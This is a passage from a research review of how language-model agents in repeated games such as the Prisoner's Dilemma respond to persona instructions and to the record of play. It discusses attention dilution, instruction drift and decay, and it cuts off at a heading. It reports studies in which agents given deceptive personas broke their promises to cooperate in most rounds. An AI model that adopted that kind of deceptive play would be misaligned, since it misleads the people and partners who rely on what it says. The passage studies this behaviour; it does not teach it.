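The cooperative opening move inflates the declines in the top row by about six points each. In the bottom row, agents with no record and no notes did not change, while cooperation among agents with notes but no record fell from 18.8% of rounds to 12.2%. Their notes were the main thing that could have built up from round to round, so this drop is the best evidence in the study that an agent's own words can shift its later play. But it comes from only twelve runs, and the notes may have contained information about the partner.

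Agents that wrote notes also cooperated less before the wipe. Without memory, they cooperated in 18.8% of early rounds, compared with 50% for agents that wrote no notes. Reading their earlier notes may have made them less cooperative, but having to deliberate may be enough to lower cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game, so there was no history. The model contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Making it reconsider its first decision lowered cooperation by 57.7%, and making it reason in five or six steps lowered cooperation by about as much.

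Li and Shirado found a similar gap between models in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-4o cooperated 95 times out of 100 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated only 16 times. This kind of deliberation could explain why agents that wrote notes cooperated less. It is a weaker explanation for the further decline during the game, since the agents were already deliberating in round 0.

An experimenter could separate the effect of writing notes from the effect of rereading them by having agents write notes that they are never shown again. If cooperation is just as low, the writing is responsible. Monoli and colleagues propose a related experiment for future work that would replace an agent's notes with different ones instead of deleting parts of the record.

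### The missing comparison

These results do not directly test the abstract's claim about initial prompts, because the experiment does not vary the instruction. Four models, two memory settings, two reflection settings and three repetitions account for all 48 runs, and none of the paper's seven tables separates agents by instruction. The three main findings in its conclusion concern retaliation, the wipe and the notes. If the team did run the instructed and uninstructed agents that the abstract describes, the paper does not report the results.

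The agents did have some kind of instruction. Monoli and colleagues write that each round's prompt included the agent's "assigned behavioral profile", but they don't say what the profiles were or whether they differed between agents. Even if the experiment had shown that history overrode these profiles, the agents reread them every round, so the result would not have been about instructions given only at the start.

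More charitably, "alignment" here may mean the cooperative tendency a model acquires in training, which is how Monoli and colleagues use the word elsewhere in the paper when they describe agents without memory. The collapse in round 1 would then be their evidence, and it does show that one hostile move can outweigh a model's inclination to open with cooperation. But that inclination is only a default, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether a model would disregard an explicit order to keep cooperating.

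The agents also had to state their strategy with each move, and the experimenters planned to look for cases in which an agent announced cooperation and then defected. Such cases might have helped distinguish an agent that had changed its aim from one that was failing to carry it out, but the paper reports no results from this check.

The same set-up could test the claim if the initial instruction were added as a factor. The experimenters would tell a third of the agents to always cooperate, tell another third to always defect, and give the rest no instruction. At three runs per combination, this would take 144 runs instead of 48.

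## How long persona and strategy instructions shape play

Monoli and colleagues reported no comparison between agents with different instructions, but several other teams did. The experiments below all assigned personas rather than strategy rules such as tit-for-tat. Experiments in which a model turns an attitude into program code or pursues a business goal raise separate questions. Most of the teams published one cooperation rate per game rather than one per round, so readers have to infer from the averages how long the persona affected play.

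### A role stated once, over six rounds

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, so their results are out of date for current models. Their design is still unusual because they gave the agent its instruction only once, in the first message. That message assigned a role, such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader, and the rounds followed as further messages. The roles fell into five groups: altruistic, cooperative, selfish, competitive, and a control group with a neutral text or none.

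Each agent played separate six-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, against four scripted partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. Phelps and Russell also varied details such as capital letters, the names of the moves and whether the agent had to explain its choices, so that no result would depend on one wording. They tested 450 combinations of role and wording, with 72 games for each.

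The same agents also played a one-round dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give away:

| Role | Cooperation over six rounds | Share given away in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

These averages imply that the roles affected cooperation in at least two of the six rounds. A role that affected only the opening move could change the cooperation rate by at most one sixth, or 17 percentage points, but the altruistic and competitive groups are 33 points apart.

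The limit is higher for some partners. For the June 2023 version, the coefficients of Phelps and Russell's statistical model imply that a typical altruistic agent cooperated with a constant cooperator in about 83% of rounds, and a typical selfish agent in about 35%. A gap of 48 points requires a difference in at least three of the six rounds. With a constant defector, the figures are about 49% and 23%. Each partner made the same moves whatever the agent's role, so those moves can't explain the gaps. But the conversation also included the agent's own earlier moves, and some agents may simply have continued as they began.

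Phelps and Russell report the response to the partner as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the number of cooperative moves per defection. This table shows how many times higher the odds were with a constant cooperator than with a constant defector:

| Role | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Cooperative | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
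| Control | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Selfish | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The cooperative role allows reciprocity, so agents with a ratio of 6.3 may still have been following their instructions. But an altruist who gives at personal cost should cooperate even with a defector, and Phelps and Russell had predicted this. The ratio of 5.2 suggests that a hostile partner's record weakened the altruistic role's influence within six rounds. This weakening had largely disappeared in the November version, where altruistic agents cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner.

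The published figures cover whole games, so whether the roles were fading by round 6 is unknown. Phelps and Russell at first included a term they call the time step in their statistical model, and it had no significant effect. This term numbered the three repetitions of each game, not the rounds, so its lack of a significant effect is not evidence that the roles lasted.

### Benevolent and deceptive agents over thirty rounds

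*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports on games five times as long, at 30 rounds, with the usual payoffs. The agents all used Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. Each chosen move had a 10% chance of being flipped by the program, and the prompt warned that players sometimes take unintended actions. Every round's prompt restated the persona and showed the full record. Each pair of personas played 15 games with messages between the players and 15 without.

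There were three personas. The neutral agent had no motive beyond its own payoff. The deceptive agent cared more about its own payoff than its opponent's and could consider misleading the opponent. The benevolent agent cared about both payoffs equally and did not wish to deceive, but was told "you will defend your score if they try to exploit it".

Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared each agent's intended moves with the moves that many known strategies would have made in the same game. The deceptive agents most closely matched the strategy "always defect", with or without messages. The benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them.

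The experimenters do not give a cooperation rate for each pair of personas, but their average payoffs allow an estimate. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 points more. In the other two outcomes both players get the same. Call the cooperation rates c₁ and c₂, the average payoffs per round π₁ and π₂, and the share of rounds in which both cooperated m. Then:

> c₁ − c₂ = (π₂ − π₁) / 5

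> c₁ + c₂ = (π₁ + π₂ − 2 + 2m) / 3

The value of m is unknown, but it can't be below zero or above the lower of the two cooperation rates. That leaves a range for each rate:

| Partner of the benevolent agent | Payoffs (benevolent, partner) | Benevolent agent cooperated | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.34, 1.84 | 31–47% | 41–57% |
| Benevolent | 1.90, 1.90 | 30–45% | 30–45% |
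| Deceptive | 1.68, 1.63 | 21–32% | 22–33% |

These rates count moves after the random flips, so a player that always meant to defect would have a cooperation rate of 10%, and one that always meant to cooperate would have a rate of 90%. The payoffs seem to come from the games with messages, because the benevolent persona earns the most against every partner, which matches what the experimenters report for that condition.

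The benevolent agents cooperated about 10 percentage points less often than their neutral partners and no more often than their deceptive partners. By the same calculation, two neutral agents cooperated in 44 to 67% of rounds, probably more often than two benevolent agents did. Benevolent agents never defected after promising to cooperate, while neutral agents did so about 1% of the time and deceptive agents 84% of the time.

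The benevolent agents may have cooperated rarely because they followed their persona, rather than because thirty rounds of history overrode it. The persona allowed retaliation, and random flips made partners who meant to cooperate appear to defect. In the games with messages, the benevolent agents' play came closest to hard tit-for-tat, which defects if the partner has defected in any of the last three rounds. Suppose two players follow that rule exactly. At least one move flips in 19% of rounds, so on average the first flip comes in about round 5. After that, each player keeps seeing a recent defection by the other, and they almost never return to cooperation. Both would mean to cooperate in only about a fifth of the 30 rounds. An agent that took the persona's clause about defending its score seriously could therefore cooperate as rarely as these agents did.

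Agents with the deceptive persona did not quite always choose to defect. Because the flips changed some intended moves, two players who always meant to defect would earn 1.29 points per round on average. Pairs of deceptive agents earned 1.45, so they must have occasionally chosen to cooperate.

Before round 1, each agent also privately wrote which strategy it intended to follow. Tirapongprasert and colleagues never showed the agent this declaration again and do not compare it with the agent's play. Even if the two had matched closely, it would have been hard to attribute the match to the persona, because the prompt for the declaration contained only the rules of the game.

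The paper's only move-by-move account of the Prisoner's Dilemma covers two neutral agents. Without messages, the pair cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other, and by round 20 both had settled into defection. The paper gives only whole-game figures for the personas, so it is unclear whether the benevolent agents cooperated freely for five rounds and then stopped, or were wary from the start.

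### The same persona in another format

Besides the format of the persona, whose effect on GPT-5.2 appeared earlier, Ye and colleagues varied the wording of the game and the format of the record in their ten-round games. Persona, rules and record were separate parts of the prompt, which suggests that the agents saw the persona again in each round. The results are averages over whole runs:

| What changed | Model | Effect on cooperation |
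|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | GPT-5.2 | up to 76 points |
| Format of the persona | Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| Format of the persona | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| Format of the persona | DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |
| Wording of the game | GPT-5.2 | smaller, but consistently higher with moral wording |
| Format of the record | GPT-5.2 | mostly under 10 points |

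The largest figures come from games between two agents with the same persona format. Each agent's early moves could influence the other's later ones, so these games are harder to interpret than games against a scripted partner. Against a partner that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents with the persona in a table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the same persona in plain prose. Cooperating with this partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. In practically every round, then, the agents with the table must have defected and those with the prose must have cooperated.

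In this case, the average does reflect what happened in individual rounds. The difference between the two formats was still at its maximum in round 10, although the partner had made the same moves in every game. Both versions told the agent to maximize its payoff, but the agent chose the moves that did so only when given the table. An experimenter who had tested only the prose version might have mistakenly attributed the cooperation to ten rounds of friendly history.

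Ye and colleagues showed the same moves in different formats, so the small effect of format does not mean that the record itself has little influence. Changing the moves would test that influence.

### Personality scores as instructions

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), at Shizuoka University in Japan, gave their agents personality scores instead of a character sketch. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, they first had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 fill in a standard questionnaire on the Big Five, five dimensions many psychologists use to describe personality. They then put the model's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, into the prompt for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In a further experiment, they changed one score at a time to 1 or 5. Their prompts followed those of Fontana and colleagues, who restated the instructions every round.

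Each agent played 100 games against each of five partners: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random. Agreeableness, which covers empathy and tolerance towards others, had by far the strongest effect. When it was set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any partner in 5,000 moves per model. The instruction therefore had as much effect in round 10 as in round 1.

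A score of 5 had a weaker effect. It made GPT-4o more cooperative towards the constant defector and the random partner, which lowered its own game score, but the agents still adjusted to their partners. The extra cooperation that high agreeableness produced towards exploitative partners shrank from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Sakai and colleagues conclude that personality text biases behaviour without determining it. This fits the results for high scores, but not those for GPT-4o and GPT-5 at the lowest agreeableness.

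A review of GPT-5's individual moves showed that, without any personality text, it often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. With its own measured personality scores in the prompt, including 4.27 for agreeableness, it cooperated nearly 100% of the time with always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. So the personality text must have changed its choice in round 10, even after nine rounds of history. GPT-5 was set to minimal reasoning in these games, and more reasoning might have brought the final defection back.

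Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, produced similar traits by altering the model's internal activations while it ran. This method needs no written persona, so the context contains no persona instruction for a long game history to override. More agreeable agents were again easier to exploit, and they also lied less, whatever their opponent did.

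### Backstories on a network

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) report a cooperation rate for every round, which most of the other studies do not. They repeated a large human experiment with Llama 4 agents, on networks of 625 and 604 players. Each round, an agent chose one move to play with all its neighbours. Every prompt included the agent's backstory but showed only the previous round of play. One version of the backstory made the agent a high school student, another stated its gender, and a third did both.

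Under all three backstories, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, much as it had among the human players. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found no significant difference between the backstories and used only the student version from then on. However, they tested this indirectly, by measuring how far each cooperation curve lay from the human one, and two different curves can be equally far from it. Most conditions also had only one run.

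The experiment can't show history overriding a persona, because being a student or a woman doesn't call for either move. The system prompt also told agents that nobody expected them to behave in any particular way. The instruction with clear consequences for play was to earn as much as possible, and every agent received it.

The story in which a task is set can affect an agent's behaviour more than its persona does. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same structure and types of action, and presented them as a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder mystery. Across 1,890 sessions with three models and ten personas, the story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variance in how often agents read documents, talked to characters or ran tests than the persona did. This result concerns the description of a task rather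 than the build-up of history, because the games were not repeated games between players and the program cleared the agent's context between stages. Personas carried over best between stories when they named concrete actions, for example by stating a preference for learning through conversation. When the experimenters removed such words from one persona but kept its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95%.

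### Whether selfish instructions last better

In two of these experiments, agents followed selfish instructions much more consistently than kind ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected when given the lowest agreeableness score, but they still responded to the partner when given the highest. Gemma's deceptive agents mostly defected, but its benevolent agents did not mostly cooperate. The older results of Phelps and Russell show no such imbalance. Their altruistic group cooperated in 67% of rounds, while their competitive group defected in 66% and their selfish group in 59%.

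The game itself partly explains this. An agent can defect without its partner's help, and defecting tends to create a history that justifies further defection. If a selfish agent defects and its partner retaliates, the agent has a second reason to defect, in addition to its instruction. When a benevolent agent meets a defector, its instruction favors cooperating but the history favors defecting. Constant defection against a hostile partner is therefore weak evidence that a selfish instruction is still affecting play.

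Partners that reward cooperation are a harder test of whether selfish instructions last. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, an agent that always defects earns 14 points (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while one that always cooperates earns 30. GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time when their agreeableness was set to 1, so they gave up more than half of the available points. They acted out a disagreeable character even though a merely self-interested player would have cooperated for most of the game, so the incentives of the repeated game can't explain why the instruction lasted.

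A model's default behaviour also matters, because a kind instruction can change little if the model already cooperates without a persona. The altruistic roles in Phelps and Russell's experiments raised cooperation by 11 points over the control group, and the competitive roles lowered it by 22. In the fixed-history test by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated so readily by default that the instruction to be a saint could change its choice in only one situation.

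The personas were not worded symmetrically either. Gemma's benevolent persona allowed retaliation, but its deceptive persona had no matching clause about rewarding a partner who cooperates. A fairer comparison would set "cooperate even if your partner exploits you" against "defect even if your partner cooperates", and include a control with no persona.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran a second game with the same model and personas, and the results suggest that the game can matter more than the persona. In each round, four players choose between harvesting apples for themselves and cleaning up pollution that would otherwise stop the apples from growing. Cleaners earn nothing that round and can't exclude a player who never cleans. When one deceptive agent played with three benevolent or three neutral ones, those three cleaned 62 to 63% of the time without messages and 71 to 78% with them.

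The need to control pollution may explain why these agents seemed far more generous than the benevolent agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pollution rises by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so the group needs two cleaners per round to keep it steady. If the deceptive agent never cleans, the other three each have to clean two thirds of the time on average, which is close to what they did. A purely self-interested player would also have reason to clean before the apples ran out. The deceptive agent earned more than its companions in both conditions, but the gap was much wider when it could send messages. It then earned 7.13 points per round against 1.38 for each of the three benevolent agents, compared with 3.76 against 2.14 without messages.

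## How an instruction loses weight as the context grows

Whole-game averages can't show whether an instruction fades during play. Researchers who study long conversations have looked at fading more directly, and many suspect it comes from dilution, in which the instruction loses influence because it stays the same length while the text around it grows.

### Attention and the arithmetic of dilution

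Today's language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens. To choose the next token, a transformer combines information from the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Each layer of the network contains several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a score s, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information held at those tokens:

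> weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Because the weights must add up to 1, each new token takes some weight from the others. In the simplest case, called uniform attention, all scores are equal, and the instruction's share of the weight is its length divided by the length of the context. Suppose an instruction has 100 tokens and each round adds 60. After r rounds, its share is 100/(100 + 60r):

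| Rounds played | Tokens in context | Share with equal weights | Share if instruction tokens count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 700 | 14% | 63% |
| 100 | 6,100 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 500 | 30,100 | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Real attention heads don't weight all tokens equally. But even giving the instruction ten times the weight of other tokens only delays the decline by a factor of ten, as the last column shows.

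The formula doesn't include the instruction's position, so a rebuilt prompt that contains the instruction once and the full record dilutes the instruction as much as a growing conversation does. Limiting the history to ten rounds would hold the instruction's share at 14% however long the game lasted. Llama2 fits this account, since it kept defecting against the constant defector only with the ten-round window. Llama3 and GPT-3.5 showed no such weakness, so the formula alone does not predict what a given model will do.

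A diluted instruction can still matter a great deal. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps lasting instructions in a fixed block and retrieves only the relevant parts of a long conversation. Removing the block lowered the system's score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95.

### Eight rounds of conversation

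*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test in which two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100 that covered five kinds of instruction, such as playing a character, remembering certain facts or using a certain language.

To measure adherence in a given round, they replaced the other chatbot's message in that round with a test question, and a program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

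Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt significantly less by the eighth round. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by 10%. The problem persists in newer models. In *One Battle After Another* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in long conversations, GPT-5 had the best stability score of the models tested, at 66.4%.

LLaMA2 also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction. Dilution alone would not cause this, because a model whose own instruction only lost weight should return to its default behaviour.

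Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to its system prompt. In their example, which shows one attention head in 12 conversations, the share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the model had attended equally to every token, the share would have fallen with each new one, whoever wrote it. They explain the pattern using a simplified transformer, in which the model's own text stays close to the system prompt in the network's internal representation, while the other speaker's text introduces new directions. If this held in games, the partner's messages would dilute an instruction more than the agent's own reasoning would.

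Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1 and scales down the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 1.6% becomes about 13%. They compared it with repeating the system prompt and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three made the model follow the system prompt more closely but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. For the same drop in test score, split-softmax did at least as well as the others overall, though repetition worked better late in the conversation.

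This is only weak evidence that falling attention caused the drift, because increasing attention to an instruction might make a model follow it more closely even if something else had weakened its effect. Li and colleagues present attention decay as a hypothesis.

### How a prompt's trace decays

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) studied how much of a prompt remains in a transformer's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token. The paper includes a mathematical bound and an experiment that manipulates attention. Its title refers to the physics result that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

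Xiang gave a model two different prompts, held the history fixed by following each with the same human-written text, and measured the difference between the hidden states as the text went on. Any difference had to come from the prompts because the text after them was identical.

The theorem applies to transformers that normalize the input of each layer, as most current ones do. Normalization puts a ceiling on the attention scores. The theorem also assumes that the values to be normalized never come too close to zero, which Xiang checked on texts of about 1,000 tokens but did not prove in general. For a prompt of P tokens and a network of L layers, the difference after t further tokens then obeys

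> difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the network but not on P or t. The factor P/t is dilution. Because the scores have a ceiling, no token can receive more than a fixed multiple of an equal share, so the weight on the whole prompt must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm comes from what Xiang calls relay: tokens that attended to the prompt carry some of its information, and later tokens can pick it up from them. Relay slows the decay but can't stop it.

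The two prompts' effects on the next token therefore also converge, provided the text after the prompts is the same. In a repeated game, an instruction's direct effect would then tend to zero as the record of play grows. The theorem does not cover models that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, because the number of tokens they attend to stops growing.

However, C is so large in trained networks that the bound is too loose to be useful for a game. In some layers of Pythia-160m, the smallest model Xiang measured, the bound becomes informative only when t is far above ten million times the prompt's length. With a 100-token instruction and 60 tokens per round, a game would need more than 16 million rounds to reach that point.

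Xiang's measurements on existing open models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, are more useful here. Beyond the first layers, the difference between the hidden states for two prompts shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the length of the text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. When the text became ten times longer, the difference fell to between 20% and 28% of its earlier size. Prompts that differed more left a larger difference in the hidden states, but it faded at the same rate for two unrelated sentences as for two that differed in one word.

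To test whether dilution causes this decay, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew, by just enough to cancel dilution if attention were uniform. In the deepest layer measured in Pythia-160m, this lowered α, which measures how fast the prompt's trace fades, from 0.65 to 0.25. Tuning the increase separately for each head lowered α to about zero, so the trace stopped fading. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long passage just after the prompt, and α fell only to 0.53.

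The placebo makes it unlikely that the boost worked merely by disrupting the network. But the version tuned for each head raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by at least 140%. The experiment shows that this decay depends on dilution in Pythia-160m, a small model not trained to follow instructions.

Xiang also tried a milder boost to the attention a small chat model gave an instruction to answer only in French, and the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In a larger version of the model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text, so extra attention to the instruction helped whether or not it increased to match the dilution.

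### Why attention weights are a poor guide

These results also cast doubt on using the attention an instruction receives to measure its influence. Attention weights understate that influence because later tokens can relay information from the prompt. In untrained networks, this relay accounted for 73 to 97% of the remaining trace beyond the first layer.

Other attention weights overstate the prompt's influence, because trained models often put a lot of attention on the first token or on punctuation, whatever the prompt is about. When Xiang adjusted the heads to keep their attention to the prompt from falling, the prompt's trace in some layers grew instead of staying level. The attention share that Li and colleagues tracked is therefore weak evidence of how much of the system prompt survived.

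A prompt can also affect later output indirectly, through the text it has already led the model to write. Xiang let models write freely and had a simple classifier guess from a short passage which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail or a change of genre, but it identified the prompt's language more than 80% of the time. The prompt's language influences the first words, and each later word continues a text already in that language. An instruction to cooperate could last in the same way if it produced a cooperative opening.

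### The argument that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that models move ever further from their instructions. They measured drift as the divergence D between a model's probabilities for the next token and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference that kept to the goal. Their model of how D changes from one turn to the next is

> Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + noise − effect of reminders

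If g is negative when D is high and positive when D is low, it pulls D back towards a stable level D*. They estimated D* by fitting a straight line, a + bD, to the changes in D and taking D* = −a/b.

In one test, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as using a formal tone, while the user made increasingly conflicting requests. In another, models played airline and shop customers with set goals for about ten turns. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. Reminders of the goal lowered average divergence in the customer test by 6 to 12%. In the rewriting test, reminders lowered the estimated divergence level for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but slightly raised it for the 70B version, from 14.8 to 15.7.

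The evidence that a force pulls the model back is weaker than it looks. If D varied at random around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope b would be close to −1 without any such force. The slopes for LLaMA-3.1-70B were −1.05 and −1.01. The slope for the 8B version with reminders was −2.44, which would make each deviation opposite in sign to the last and 1.44 times as large, so D would never settle. The data support only the claim that D had no strong upward trend over eight to ten turns.

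Drift can also level off when the model has lost the instruction completely. Once a model behaves as it would without the instruction, it can't drift any further for that reason, so a stable level of drift is reassuring only if the instruction still affects the model's behavior at that level. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models lost track of a user's constraints and returned to their default responses. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the related idea that models talking without a human partner converge on the character their training reinforced most.

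### Predictions for round 500

The two views disagree most clearly about very long games. Suppose that an instruction still has a direct effect in round 10 and that each round adds 60 tokens. The table shows how much of its influence would remain later, using the share of attention, the size of the trace in the hidden state and the level of drift as rough stand-ins for that influence:

| Influence compared with round 10 | Round 50 | Round 500 |
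|---|---|---|
| Dilution with equal weights | 23% | 2% |
| Xiang's measured decay, with α = 0.6 | 38% | 10% |
| Drift that has levelled off by round 10 | about 100% | about 100% |

All three rows are extrapolations. Xiang's longest texts had about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 33 rounds at this rate, and Dongre and colleagues stopped at about ten turns. A weaker trace may not weaken the effect on play proportionally. An agent that strongly favours one move might keep choosing it until the instruction's influence fell below some threshold. If two moves were nearly tied, even a small trace could decide between them. The fixed-history design described earlier could distinguish the two views if it were extended to round 500.

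### Changes that dilution cannot explain

Dilution depends on the amount of text, so it can't explain why a single move changes an agent's play. In the experiment by Monoli and colleagues, almost all agents with memory stopped cooperating after one defection. A record of one cooperative move would have been about as long, so it would have diluted any instruction about as much.

Dilution also cannot explain changes that happen while the prompt stays the same length. In the network games of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, cooperation fell in the early rounds even though every prompt restated the instructions and showed only the previous round.

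The clearest comparison comes from *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026), which gave models conversations of up to 50 turns in which all the earlier replies either followed an instruction or broke it. The instructions were easy to check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. At 50 turns, the two kinds of conversation averaged nearly the same length, 4,745 and 4,865 tokens. Llama3-70B followed the instruction in 77.5% of its final replies when the earlier replies had followed it, and in 16.1% when they had broken it.

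Robinette and colleagues also ran the same conversations without the instruction. Subtracting those results gives the instruction's direct effect on compliance, in percentage points:

| Earlier replies | Instruction | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it | Stated once | 32.5 | 26.4 | 18.2 |
| Followed it | Restated every turn | 41.1 | 36.4 | 26.1 |
| Broke it | Stated once | 41.8 | 18.2 | 7.5 |
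| Broke it | Restated every turn | 58.6 | 40.4 | 22.9 |

In every row, the instruction's effect shrinks as the context grows, as dilution predicts for an instruction stated once. Restating the instruction every turn should keep its share of the context roughly constant, but its effect still fell by more than half when the earlier replies broke the instruction, so something in those replies must have worked against it. Hong and colleagues call this kind of interference from earlier errors "pollution" and treat it as a separate problem from dilution.

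Restating the instruction raised compliance after 50 turns of non-compliant replies from 16.1% to 31.4%. Sometimes an instruction stated once stops affecting replies too quickly for gradual dilution to be a plausible cause. In *DIAL* (2026), a study of methods for steering a model's responses, one trained model's replies lacked the requested concept from the second turn on when only the first turn specified it.

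Robinette and colleagues tested older open models in conversations, where a reply either obeys a rule or breaks it. In a game, the content of the game record can also give the agent a good reason to change its move. Liu and colleagues replaced rounds in the record with invented cooperative ones but kept its length the same, so dilution of the instruction by a longer context can't explain any resulting change in play.

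## How the partner's record changes play under a fixed instruction

Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same instruction and varied only the visible record, so any difference in play must come from the record or from the way the prompt presents it. In every round, the prompt included the instruction to "maximize your total payoff in the long run", the rules, the 99% chance of another round and a reminder that the other player would see the current move later. The record appeared below that, with one short line of moves and payoffs per round. The agents reasoned in writing before each move, but the program did not copy this reasoning into later prompts.

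The experimenters tested seven open models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model played copies of itself in four games:

| Game | Cooperating means | Points each if all cooperate | Points each if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | choosing the cooperative move | 200 | 100 |
| Public goods game, three players | paying 1 point into the pot | 1.5 | 1 |
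| Traveler's Dilemma | claiming 5, the highest amount | 5 | 2 |
| Trust Game | choosing the cooperative move | 10 | 4 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player who claimed less gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2, so claiming 4 against a 5 earns 6 points. The Trust Game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a player can earn 20 points by defecting while the other cooperates.

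Liu and colleagues tested every model in every game with history windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. They ran each combination three times, for up to 500 rounds per run.

### Cooperation under longer windows

Between windows of 2 and 80 rounds, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game. Some of the cooperation rates, in percent:

| Game | Model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
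|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public goods | Llama-4-Scout | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Trust Game | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Trust Game | Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

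The 18 declines range from 3 points for Mistral in the Trust Game to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. The other ten pairings mostly stayed at 95% or above with windows of two rounds or more, although Qwen dipped to 90.2% in the Trust Game. With a window of zero, most of the ten were far below 95%, contrary to Liu and colleagues' report that they stayed at or above that level whatever the window.

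Much of the drop in cooperation occurred while the history window was still short. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 84.9% of its Prisoner's Dilemma moves with a window of three rounds and in 36.2% with a window of five. The longer window added only two short lines to the prompt, far too little text to dilute the instruction.

The jump in cooperation between windows of zero and one has a different cause. Gemma cooperated in 2.7% of its Prisoner's Dilemma moves with no history and in 100% with a window of one round. That 100% includes round 1, when there was no record, so Gemma cannot have been reacting to its partner. But the prompt specified how many past rounds the agent could see. An agent that expects to see nothing may treat each round as a separate game, in which defecting earns more.

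### Swapping the record for invented cooperation

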